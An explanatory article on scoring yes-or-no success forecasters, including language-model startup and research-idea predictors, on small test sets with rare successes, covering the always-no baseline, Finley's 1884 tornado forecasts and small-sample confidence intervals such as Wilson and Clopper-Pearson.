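# Comparing yes-or-no success forecasters on a few dozen cases when success is rare

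## What does it mean to score a yes-or-no success forecaster?

A yes-or-no success forecaster is a person, committee or computer program that predicts whether a project will succeed. To score the forecaster, an evaluator waits for the outcomes, counts the correct predictions and usually compares the count with a rival's. Weather services score their warnings in much the same way, but they can check a forecast the next day and collect hundreds of cases a year. Startups, crowdfunding campaigns and research ideas yield far fewer cases, and often only a handful of those succeed, which makes the percentage of correct predictions harder to interpret.

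### Who wants such forecasts, and why the tests are small

Venture capital is the clearest example, since investors see far more young companies than they can fund. In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) tested a system built from language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that collects facts about a startup, argues for and against investing, and recommends investing if the resulting score passes a cut-off. They ran it on 259 startups that five venture funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. By September 2025, a quarter of the startups had succeeded, which they defined as raising a Series A round (typically the first big round after seed money) or any later round.

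Crowdfunding outcomes are known sooner. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked language models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors to forecast which of 30 technology projects still collecting money on Kickstarter would raise the most. The final sums ranged from $10 to $481,926. The forecasters ranked the projects instead of giving yes-or-no answers, but a cutoff in each ranking would turn it into yes-or-no forecasts, and a cutoff in the sums raised would separate successes from failures.

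Research groups have a similar problem, with more ideas than they can try. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small language models to pick the better of two ideas before anyone runs the experiment, so that researchers need to implement only a shortlist. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same kind, built from published conference papers. Both papers compare ideas in pairs, and every pair has a winner, so success is not rare in their data. It may well be rare for a laboratory that considers its ideas one at a time and asks whether each will work.

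These tests are small because success takes years to confirm. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge startup founders from their career histories. It counts a founder as successful only if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that amount. Startups typically take 8 to 12 years to reach that point, so an evaluator who collects forecasts today would have to wait until well into the 2030s to score them under this definition.

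Evaluators can avoid the wait for outcomes by using old cases, but a language model's training data may include those outcomes, and the evaluators have to reconstruct what an investor could have known at the time. Bae and colleagues started from 3,441 companies and ended with 259, largely because they required information that predated the investment decision. Csaszar and colleagues used only projects launched after the models' training data ended.

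Comparing a forecaster with human experts takes time and money. Wen and colleagues tested their AI system on 1,585 pairs of ideas but compared it with experts on only 45. Five specialists judged each of those pairs, at about nine minutes per judgement; at that rate, the full set would have taken some 1,200 hours of expert time. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), and the experts' majority vote got 22 (48.9%). Learning the outcomes can take even more of both when nobody has tried the ideas yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a study of whether AI-written research ideas hold up in practice, had to recruit 43 expert researchers to carry out the ideas.

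A test that looks large can depend on very few human decisions. In Bae and colleagues' data, the venture funds had invested in 6 of the 259 startups, and 2 of the 6 succeeded. The researchers used half of the startups to tune the system and the other half for the final test, so the human record in the final test consists of only three investments.

### Forty projects and two forecasters

In an invented example, an evaluator has 40 projects, of which 6 succeed and 34 fail. The evaluator has already set the success threshold, which is the outcome level (such as an amount of money raised) that separates success from failure. Two forecasters, A and B, have each reviewed all 40 projects and flagged the ones they expect to succeed. An unflagged project counts as a prediction of failure.

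Every call then falls into one of four cells. JMA, Japan's weather agency, calls them hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. A hit is a flagged success, a false alarm is a flagged failure, a miss is an unflagged success, and a correct negative is an unflagged failure. In machine-learning papers, the same cells are called true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

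| | Project succeeded (6) | Project failed (34) |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged it | 3 hits | 2 false alarms |
| A did not flag it | 3 misses | 32 correct negatives |
| B flagged it | 4 hits | 6 false alarms |
| B did not flag it | 2 misses | 28 correct negatives |

The base rate is the share of cases that succeed, here 6 of 40, or 15%. It depends on the test set, not on either forecaster, and can differ greatly from the rate outside the test. Chen and colleagues' set of 9,000 founders contains 810 successes, a base rate of 9%, but they put the rate in the market at 1.9%. At that rate, 40 startups drawn at random would contain fewer than one success on average.

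The other scores come from dividing one part of the table by another. *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (Berrar, 2024) gives the standard formulas for accuracy, sensitivity and precision.

- Accuracy is the share of all calls that were correct: hits plus correct negatives, divided by all cases.
- Sensitivity is the share of successes that the forecaster flagged: hits divided by hits plus misses. Many papers call it recall.
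- The false alarm rate is the share of failures that the forecaster flagged: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct negatives.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that succeeded: hits divided by hits plus false alarms.

The table below adds a third forecaster, the always-no baseline, which predicts failure for every project without using any information about them.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Always-no |
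|---|---|---|---|
| Projects flagged | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 35/40 = 87.5% | 32/40 = 80% | 34/40 = 85% |
| Sensitivity | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% | 0/6 = 0% |
| False alarm rate | 2/34 = 6% | 6/34 = 18% | 0/34 = 0% |
| Precision | 3/5 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% | undefined |

The false alarm rate is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, which divides the number of false alarms by the number of flags. 4IWVM (2009), a tutorial on checking forecasts, lists the rate alongside a measure abbreviated FAR, which usually stands for the ratio. A's two false alarms give a rate of 6% (2 of 34 failures) but a ratio of 40% (2 of 5 flags). Anyone comparing figures from two publications has to check which denominator each one used.

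### From these forty projects to the next ones

A did better than B on these 40 projects, 35 to 32, and no statistical test can change that. But an investor choosing between them wants to know which will do better on next year's projects, so the 40 matter as a sample of the kind of project that will come along.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy while showing no significant difference in generalized accuracy. A's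 87.5% is its benchmark accuracy, and the generalized accuracy of both A and B is unknown.

Berrar states two assumptions for generalizing from the sample to the population: the test cases are a random sample from that population, and the prediction for one case is independent of the prediction for another. Berrar adds that both may be violated in practice. The 259 startups in *DIALECTIC*, for example, are not quite a random sample of the funds' watchlists. The last filter kept only companies that the researchers could find in an old snapshot of a business database, and it raised the share of successes from 22% to 25%. Companies that leave good records thus seem to have been somewhat more successful than the others.

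Suppose the assumptions hold and the evaluator could repeatedly draw a fresh set of 40 projects and score A on each. A might get 35 right on one set, 31 on the next and 37 on the third. The evaluator has only one set, and a confidence interval uses that set to express how far off its figure could be. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Berrar gives a small example in which a classifier finds 3 of 5 positive cases. Its sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 95%.

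The 95% is how often intervals computed this way would contain the true value over many repeated studies. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) write that a particular interval either contains the true value or does not, and that it is a mistake to say it has a 95% chance of containing it. They add that the 95% is correct only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are.

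A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if a hypothesis were true, for instance that A and B are equally accurate on future projects. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual under that hypothesis. Berrar gives the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80. The evaluator shuffles the success labels in the training data, which destroys any real link between the cases and their outcomes, then retrains and rescores the classifier, and repeats this 10,000 times. If 300 of the retrained classifiers reach a sensitivity of 0.80 or better, the p-value is 300/10,000, or 0.03.

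The 0.03 was calculated on the assumption that the classifier has learned nothing, so it does not mean there is a 3% chance that this is true. Similarly, a p-value of 0.40 from a comparison of A and B would not show that they are equally good, because the result would also fit many other hypotheses, including some in which A is much better. Greenland and colleagues add that the calculation assumes nobody chose this particular analysis because of its result.

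Experts make these mistakes too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret such results. The studies had more than 15,000 participants in all, and misunderstanding was widespread in every group. One common error was reading the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

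### Where A and B disagree

A and B judged the same 40 projects, so the evaluator can compare their calls project by project. Their separate totals do not show how the calls overlap. A had three hits and B had four, but B's four could include all of A's three or almost none of them. The calls in the example overlap as follows.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
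|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Failures | 1 | 1 | 5 | 27 | 34 |

A and B made the same call on 31 of the 40 projects, so they were both right or both wrong on each of those. They disagreed on the other nine. A was right on six of these: one success that B missed and five failures that B flagged as successes. B was right on three: two successes that A missed and one failure that A flagged as a success. A therefore made three more correct calls than B overall.

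The investor has to pick one of them for next year's projects using only these 40. Is A's lead of three calls evidence that A is the better forecaster?

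## How accurate is a forecaster that always predicts failure?

The always-no baseline, which takes no skill to apply, predicted one fewer of the 40 projects correctly than A and two more than B. Results like these are common when success is rare, and meteorologists encountered them as early as 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the episode. Twice a day, Finley stated whether conditions were favorable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He scored "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. His 2,803 forecasts included 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives, so 2,708 of them (96.6%) were correct.

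Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. No tornado occurred on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, so a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, because tornadoes are very rare.

Murphy reprints Finley's results by month, and they show where the shortfall arose. (The reprint gives 774 forecasts for March, but the parts add up to 771, which also fits the overall total.)

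| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Finley's accuracy | Always-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 | 37 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 11 | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 | 2 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 | 19 | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| All | 28 | 72 | 96.6% | 98.2% |

Finley beat always-no only with the 8-hour forecasts in May, when he predicted just ten tornadoes and eight of them came.

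Gilbert proposed a score that ignores the correct negatives. It divides the hits by all the occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both, which gives Finley 28 out of 123, or 23%. Gilbert then removed the hits that a random forecaster would have had by luck, about 1.8 of the 28, and the score fell to 22%. In November the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure in *Science*. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible on some occasions and guesses at random on the rest, and calculated that this forecaster would have to be infallible on 52% of occasions to produce Finley's results. Depending on the measure, the same 2,803 forecasts score 97%, 23%, 22% or 52%.

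Finley's forecasts did contain information, even though they were less accurate overall than never predicting a tornado. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen compared what happened after each kind of forecast and found that a tornado followed 28% of the "favorable" forecasts but only 0.9% of the "unfavorable" ones, so a farmer would have wanted to know which forecast was in force.

### Hits minus false alarms

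Finley finished 44 calls behind always-no (2,708 against 2,752), and he also had 44 more false alarms than hits. The two numbers have to match. A forecaster's correct calls are its hits plus its correct negatives. Always-no is correct on every failure, and the failures are the false alarms plus the correct negatives. When one total is subtracted from the other, the correct negatives cancel:

accuracy − always-no accuracy = (hits − false alarms) / number of cases

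A forecaster's number of correct calls equals the always-no score, plus one for each flagged project that succeeds and minus one for each flagged project that fails. A had 3 hits and 2 false alarms, so it made one more correct call than always-no. B had 4 hits and 6 false alarms, so it made two fewer correct calls than always-no, although it found one more success than A.

So a forecaster beats always-no on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are hits (a precision above 50%). At exactly 50% it ties. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A classifier with 50 hits and 50 false alarms gets 90% right, and so does one that flags nothing. Another classifier flags only five cases, all correctly. Its accuracy is slightly higher, at 90.5%, even though it misses the other 95 positives.

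The identity also limits how far a forecaster can beat always-no. A perfect forecaster flags every success and no failures, so its accuracy is higher than always-no's by exactly the base rate. On the 40 projects, that is six more correct calls, or 15 percentage points. Among startups, at the 1.9% market rate that Chen and colleagues give, it would be only 1.9 points. A forecaster can trail always-no by much more, since one that flagged all 40 projects would make 28 fewer correct calls.

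### Base rates and cutting scores

Psychologists faced the same problem when they used test scores to classify patients. Meehl and Rosen gave an early general statement of it in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They added that nobody could check most published tests against this standard, because their base rates were "virtually never reported".

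The standard becomes a condition on sensitivity and the false alarm rate. If *b* is the base rate, hits make up sensitivity × *b* of all cases, and false alarms make up the false alarm rate × (1 − *b*). Hits outnumber false alarms when

sensitivity / false alarm rate > (1 − *b*) / *b*

The right-hand side is the number of failures per success, which is 5.7 for the 40 projects. The left-hand side is 8.5 for A and 3.8 for B. If each forecaster kept its sensitivity and false alarm rate on other projects, A would beat always-no wherever more than 10.5% of projects succeed, and B would wherever more than 21% do. At a base rate of 1.9%, there are about 52 failures per success, far more than 8.5 or 3.8, so neither would beat always-no.

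By the same reasoning, if accuracy is the only aim, the best cutting score (decision cut-off) is a 50% chance of success. Flagging a project with a lower chance is more likely to remove a correct call than to add one. Four of the ten projects that B flagged succeeded (40%, well below the cut-off), compared with two of the 30 that it left unflagged (7%). The flagged projects succeeded at six times the rate of the rest, but B would still have been more accurate if it had flagged none. When every project's chance of success is below 50%, even a well-informed forecaster gets the best accuracy by always predicting failure.

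### A startup forecaster that loses to always-no

In *Policy Induction*, Mu, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, write and revise a policy (a list of rules for recognizing promising founders) while going through past successes and failures. They then gave the model the policy and asked it for a one-word verdict on each founder. They defined success as Chen and colleagues did, with a threshold of $500 million.

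The researchers built four test sets to imitate the startups that a venture firm might review in a year. Each set has 40 successful founders and 2,000 unsuccessful ones, so a forecaster that always predicts failure is 98.0% accurate on every set. The paper gives its results as rates, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Test set | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Correct calls relative to always-no |
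|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 30.8% | 97.5% | −10 |
| 2 | 7 | 23 | 23.3% | 97.3% | −16 |
| 3 | 5 | 60 | 7.7% | 95.3% | −55 |
| 4 | 6 | 82 | 6.8% | 94.3% | −76 |

The mean accuracy was 96.1%, almost two points below that of always predicting failure. The mean precision was 17.2%, which is 8.8 times the base rate of 1.96%, and Mu and colleagues present this as evidence that the model can identify rare winners. A precision of 17.2% is better than random picking, which averages 1.96%, but the model would need a precision above 50% to be more accurate than always predicting failure.

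The factor of 8.8 is uncertain because precision ranged from 6.8% to 30.8% across the four sets. Averaging the four precisions also gives the 26 flags in the first set as much weight as the 88 in the fourth. Pooled, the four sets contain 26 hits among 209 flags, a precision of 12.4%, or 6.3 times the base rate.

Mu and colleagues also tried the policy on eight sets with 100 successes and 1,000 failures each, where always-no scores 90.9%. The policy beat always-no on four of these sets, the same four on which its precision was above 50%. Across the eight sets, it flagged 15% of the successes and about 2% of the failures, compared with 16% and about 2% on the sets with rarer successes. It separated successful founders from failed ones about equally well in both tests, but its overall precision was 40% on these eight sets and 12% on the sets with rarer successes, because those had 50 failures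 for every success instead of ten.

On the first of those eight sets, the researchers also ran o3, a stronger model, without any policy. It found 65 of the 100 successes and had an accuracy of 76.9%. GPT-4o mini with the policy found 20 and had an accuracy of 91.7%. The accuracy figures alone don't show that o3 found more than three times as many successes.

In the final version, o3 wrote the policy and GPT-4o mini applied it. On the four sets with 40 successes, mean precision rose to 40.5%, more than 20 times the base rate. Compared with a forecaster that always predicts failure, this version made two more correct predictions on one set, tied on another and made fewer on the other two.

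### Which baseline to beat

A forecaster that always predicts failure is one of several possible baselines, and beating each one shows something different. Meteorologists define skill as accuracy relative to a standard of reference, and Murphy lists three common standards: chance, climatology (how often the event usually happens) and persistence (assuming the weather will stay as it is).

**Random flags**, which mark as many projects as the forecaster did but pick them blindly, are the easiest baseline to beat. Ten random flags among the 40 projects would average 1.5 hits and 8.5 false alarms, for 27 correct calls. B had 32. Five random flags would average 30.5 correct calls, and A had 35. Both forecasters therefore seem to know something about the projects, though they may have been lucky (ten random flags would include at least four successes about 2.6% of the time). Finley also beats this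 baseline. A random forecaster issuing 100 tornado warnings would have been wrong 5.3% of the time, and Finley was wrong 3.4% of the time. So CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research center, puts the improvement over chance at 36%.

This baseline's weakness is that it doesn't penalize a forecaster for flagging far too many projects, because it compares the forecaster with a random one that flags the same number.

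**The best rule that ignores the cases** removes this weakness. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) considers every rule that flags a fixed number of cases at random, from none to all of them, and takes the one with the best expected score. Which rule is best depends on the score. For accuracy with rare successes, it is always-no. For sensitivity, it is flagging every case, which finds every success. For precision, the number of flags makes no difference, because randomly flagged cases succeed at the base rate on average. On the 40 projects, the scores to beat are therefore 85% for accuracy, 100% for sensitivity and 15% for precision. A beats the accuracy and precision scores, and B beats only the precision score.

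van de Bijl and colleagues call it a major warning sign when a model loses to this baseline. That seems too strong for accuracy when success is rare. B loses, and so does every version of the startup policy on average, although their flagged cases succeed far more often than the rest. The loss does show that the accuracy figure is no evidence of their ability, and an evaluator who reports it should print the always-no figure next to it.

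**A rule with one variable** is harder to beat than random flags if the variable matters. Persistence is such a rule. In 1891 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton wanted to know how much a forecast adds to what an ordinary person can tell from the sky. For the 40 projects, the rule might flag every founder who has completed a project before. If eight founders have, and three of them succeed, the rule has 3 hits and 5 false alarms, which makes 32 correct calls, the same as B. If B charges for its reviews, the investor should ask what they add to a fact that anyone can look up. The evaluator has to choose the variable before seeing the outcomes, because among enough variables one will fit 40 projects by luck.

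**Human experts** are the baseline that attracts the most attention, but how much it means to beat them depends on how accurate they are. In the test by Wen and colleagues, the AI system finished well ahead of the experts' majority vote, but the experts had done slightly worse than expected from a coin flip. Experts have often done poorly against simple formulas too. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's summary of 136 studies, in which clinicians' informal judgement was more accurate than a statistical method in at most 5%. Bokhari (2023), in *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior*, concludes that neither clinicians nor statistical instruments predict violence accurately enough to justify routine use.

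For a fair comparison, the experts also have to judge the same cases as the forecaster. Mu and colleagues describe their final policy as 7.1 times as precise as top-tier venture capital firms, whose typical success rate they put at 5.6%. But those firms chose from the startups that came to them, not from the founders in the test sets, and a different pool can have a different base rate.

A market price, such as the odds on a prediction market, would be an even stronger baseline because it combines the judgement of many people who lose money when they are wrong. A forecaster who consistently beat it would know something the traders did not. But few young startups or untested research ideas have one.

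### The investor who has to pick something

An investor may object that always-no is a useless benchmark, since a fund that never invests cannot find a winner. By the identity, even the best venture firms are less accurate than always-no. If every investment counts as a "yes", a firm with a 5.6% success rate makes about 89 fewer correct predictions than always-no per 100 investments, yet nobody concludes that the firm should not have invested.

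The objection is a valid criticism of accuracy as a measure. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, whereas in very uneven data the rare class is usually the one that matters and missing it is usually worse. Nichols, an early writer on weather forecasts, made a similar argument in 1890 that the more valuable a correct warning is relative to the harm of a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify giving it. For example, a chance of a tornado can justify a warning when the same chance of rain would not be worth mentioning.

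Suppose that the investor backs every flagged project, gaining *G* on each success and losing *L* on each failure. The total is hits × *G* minus false alarms × *L*, so backing the flagged projects makes money if precision exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% when *G* and *L* are equal and 10% when *G* is nine times *L*. In the second case, A's flags earn 3 × 9 − 2 = 25 times *L*, B's earn 4 × 9 − 6 = 30 times *L*, and always-no earns nothing. B earns more than A whenever *G* is more than four times *L*, despite having three fewer correct calls.

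An investor who must back a fixed number of projects can use a baseline that backs the same number. Five projects drawn at random from the 40 would include 0.75 successes on average, while A's five included three. B flagged ten, so it would first have to narrow them to its top five.

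## How uncertain is one accuracy figure from a few dozen cases?

A was right on 87.5% of the 40 projects. If these are a random sample of the projects that the investor will see, A's accuracy across all such projects (its true accuracy) could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%. For B, the range is about 65% to 90%. Several methods can be used to calculate these ranges, and the one in most textbooks is unreliable with so few cases.

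### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose that A's true accuracy is *p*, so each of its calls has a probability *p* of being correct. Count a correct call as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of one call is then *p*(1 − *p*), and if the *n* calls are independent, the variance of the number correct is *n* times that. Turning the number correct into a proportion means dividing it by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error, or typical distance between the observed proportion and the true one, is the square root of what remains:

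standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Because *p* is unknown, the textbook method substitutes the observed 87.5%. This gives a standard error of √(0.875 × 0.125 / 40) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points, which is about two projects out of 40. In large samples, the observed proportion follows a normal distribution and falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one 95% of the time. The textbook (Wald) interval is therefore the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for A runs from 77% to 98%.

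### Where the textbook interval fails

A forecaster that gets all 40 projects right has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0 / 40) = 0, so its textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because a forecaster with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 40 right about 13% of the time.

This happens because the formula uses the observed proportion in place of the true one. For the same reason, A's interval includes values that the data all but rule out. If A's true accuracy were 97.7%, the upper end of its interval, the standard error would be only 2.4 points, and its score of 87.5% would be more than four standard errors too low.

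Coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, measures how well a method works. If A's true accuracy were 87.5%, textbook 95% intervals from 40 projects would contain it only 88% of the time.

Coverage can also be too low when the true proportion is far from 0 or 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at a true proportion of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases but only 91.9% with 40. The number of correct calls has to be a whole number, so a small change in the sample size can move a fairly likely result from inside the limits to outside them. Many textbooks allow the interval if the expected numbers of correct and wrong calls are both at least five, but in the 40-case example both are 20 and coverage is still too low.

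Martin and Hirschberg (1995), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II*, checked the textbook 95% limits against the error rates of classifiers. They found that 12% of the results fell outside the limits, and 30% did when the classifier had made no errors in its test.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. His interval includes every true accuracy *p* that would make the observed score unsurprising, given the standard error at that *p*. For example, a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 6.8 points. A's 87.5% is 1.8 standard errors above 75%, so the interval includes 75%. It excludes 70% because A's score is 2.4 standard errors above that.

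Algebra finds the two ends directly. Write *p̂* for the observed proportion and *z* for 1.96. The interval keeps every *p* that satisfies

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives a quadratic:

(*n* + *z*²)*p*² − (2*np̂* + *z*²)*p* + *np̂*² ≤ 0

The ends of the interval are its two solutions. With *X* for the number of correct calls, they are

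(*X* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*X*(*n* − *X*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

Since *z*² is 3.84, the calculation for A goes as follows.

1. The center is (35 + 1.92) / (40 + 3.84) = 0.842.
2. The quantity under the square root is 35 × 5 / 40 + 0.96 = 5.34, and its root is 2.31.
3. The half-width is 1.96 / 43.84 × 2.31 = 0.103.
4. The interval is 0.842 ± 0.103, or 73.9% to 94.5%.

The center is below 87.5% because the formula in effect adds almost four imaginary cases, half of them correct. This pulls the interval towards 50% and gives it some width even when every forecast is correct. For 40 correct out of 40, it runs from 91% to 100%.

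A simpler version, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds two correct and two wrong calls and then applies the textbook formula. Forecaster A would have 37 correct calls out of 44, giving an interval of 73% to 95%.

The 95% Wilson interval has good coverage on average, but its coverage is not guaranteed to be 95% at every true accuracy. With 40 cases, coverage is 97% when the true accuracy is 87.5%. Brown and colleagues show that coverage drops sharply when the true accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%. With 40 cases, it falls to about 84% when the true accuracy is around 99.6%.

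### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The 1934 Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, whatever the true accuracy and the sample size, as long as the cases are independent. It uses the exact probability of each number of correct calls instead of a normal approximation. For A, the lower end is 73.2%, the accuracy at which 35 or more correct calls would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is 95.8%, the accuracy at which 35 or fewer would have that probability. The guarantee makes the interval wider than it usually needs to be, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need strict coverage.

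A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true accuracy before the evaluator sees any results. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 35 correct and 5 wrong calls, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 36 and 6 (the two counts plus one each). Its middle 95% runs from 74% to 94%.

The evaluator can say that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which a confidence interval does not allow. The same distribution gives a 59% probability that A's true accuracy is above 85%, and a 15% probability that B's is. These probabilities are only as reliable as the prior, and the method does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular true accuracy.

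Martin and Hirschberg argued against the uniform prior for classifiers because it gives too much weight to very inaccurate ones. Anyone can do reasonably well by always predicting the most common class, so they thought error rates above a third were unlikely, but a uniform prior gives such rates a probability of two-thirds. They preferred the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a case to each count instead of a whole one. The choice matters little with 40 projects, because the uniform prior carries only as much weight as two extra cases, but it matters more with six.

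| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy, 35/40 | 77–98% | 74–95% | 73–96% | 74–94% |
| B's accuracy, 32/40 | 68–92% | 65–90% | 64–91% | 65–89% |
| A perfect score, 40/40 | 100–100% | 91–100% | 91–100% | 91–100% |
| A's sensitivity, 3/6 | 10–90% | 19–81% | 12–88% | 18–82% |

For 40 cases, the three alternatives to the textbook interval agree to within a percentage point or two, so an evaluator can use any of them.

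All of the intervals for A's and B's accuracy contain 85%, the always-no score. The data therefore don't show whether either forecaster would be more or less accurate than always-no on future projects. The 85% is uncertain too, because it comes from the same 40 projects. Six successes out of 40 are compatible with a base rate from 7% to 29%, so always-no's accuracy on future projects could be between 71% and 93%.

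A and B judged the same projects, so the evidence about which is better comes from the projects on which their forecasts differed, not from whether their intervals overlap.

### Testing the intervals by simulation

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods for small evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Across these 80,000 simulated evaluations, they counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

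The textbook 95% interval covered the true accuracy too rarely at every sample size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases many times with repeats and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores, also did badly. If all 40 calls are correct, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which came close to their stated coverage even with very few questions.

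This experiment favored the Bayesian interval because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried accuracies from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%, and fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small tests, which is a safer error than being too narrow. The problem faded as the number of questions grew.

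They also simulated grouped questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so the answers are not independent. In small tests, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage. Forty projects from ten founders would raise the same problem, and all the intervals in the table would probably be too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is fine when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many cases are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

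In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 cases and agreed with only part of Bowyer and colleagues' advice. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no proportion and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 cases. But Arawjo disagrees about how to compare two models on the same questions, because a simpler non-Bayesian interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian one Bowyer and colleagues proposed. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 cases. A and B have enough cases for it to report their accuracy, but their sensitivity is calculated from only six.

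### Six successes

The sample size for a proportion is its denominator. For sensitivity, this is the number of positive cases, and for precision, it is the number of cases the classifier flagged (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). Both can be much smaller than the total number of cases. The table gives Wilson intervals for A and B.

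| Score | Denominator | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 projects | 87.5% (74–95%) | 80% (65–90%) |
| False alarm rate | 34 failures | 6% (2–19%) | 18% (8–34%) |
| Sensitivity | 6 successes | 50% (19–81%) | 67% (30–90%) |
| Precision | 5 flags for A, 10 for B | 60% (23–88%) | 40% (17–69%) |

A may find anywhere from one in five to four in five of the successful projects. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider still, from 12% to 88%. The accuracy figure looks more certain because it rests on 40 cases, but 32 of A's 35 correct calls are negatives that always-no also gets right. Five flags are too few to tell whether A's precision is above the 50% it needs to beat always-no.

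The choice of interval matters most when the denominator is this small. Anglin simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95%. The textbook interval covered the true value 66% of the time with 20 positive cases and 40% of the time with 10. A classifier that good finds all ten positives in about 60% of samples, and the textbook interval then has zero width at 100%, so it misses the true value. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals still had roughly the right coverage with 10 cases. But they can't make up for a lack of data, and with six successes they span more than 60 percentage points.

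Adding failures to the test set does not make the estimate of sensitivity more precise. If the evaluator found 560 more projects and all of them failed, A's sensitivity would still be 3 out of 6, with the same interval. Mu and colleagues' first test set had 2,000 failures but only 40 successful founders. The model flagged 8 of those 40, so the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 10% to 35%, as wide as B's interval for accuracy on 40 projects.

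The human record in Bae and colleagues' startup data is equally small. Two of the funds' six investments succeeded, which gives a precision of 33%, with an interval from 10% to 70%. A random draw would succeed 25% of the time, so the funds may have chosen better or worse than chance.

### The number of events or the event rate?

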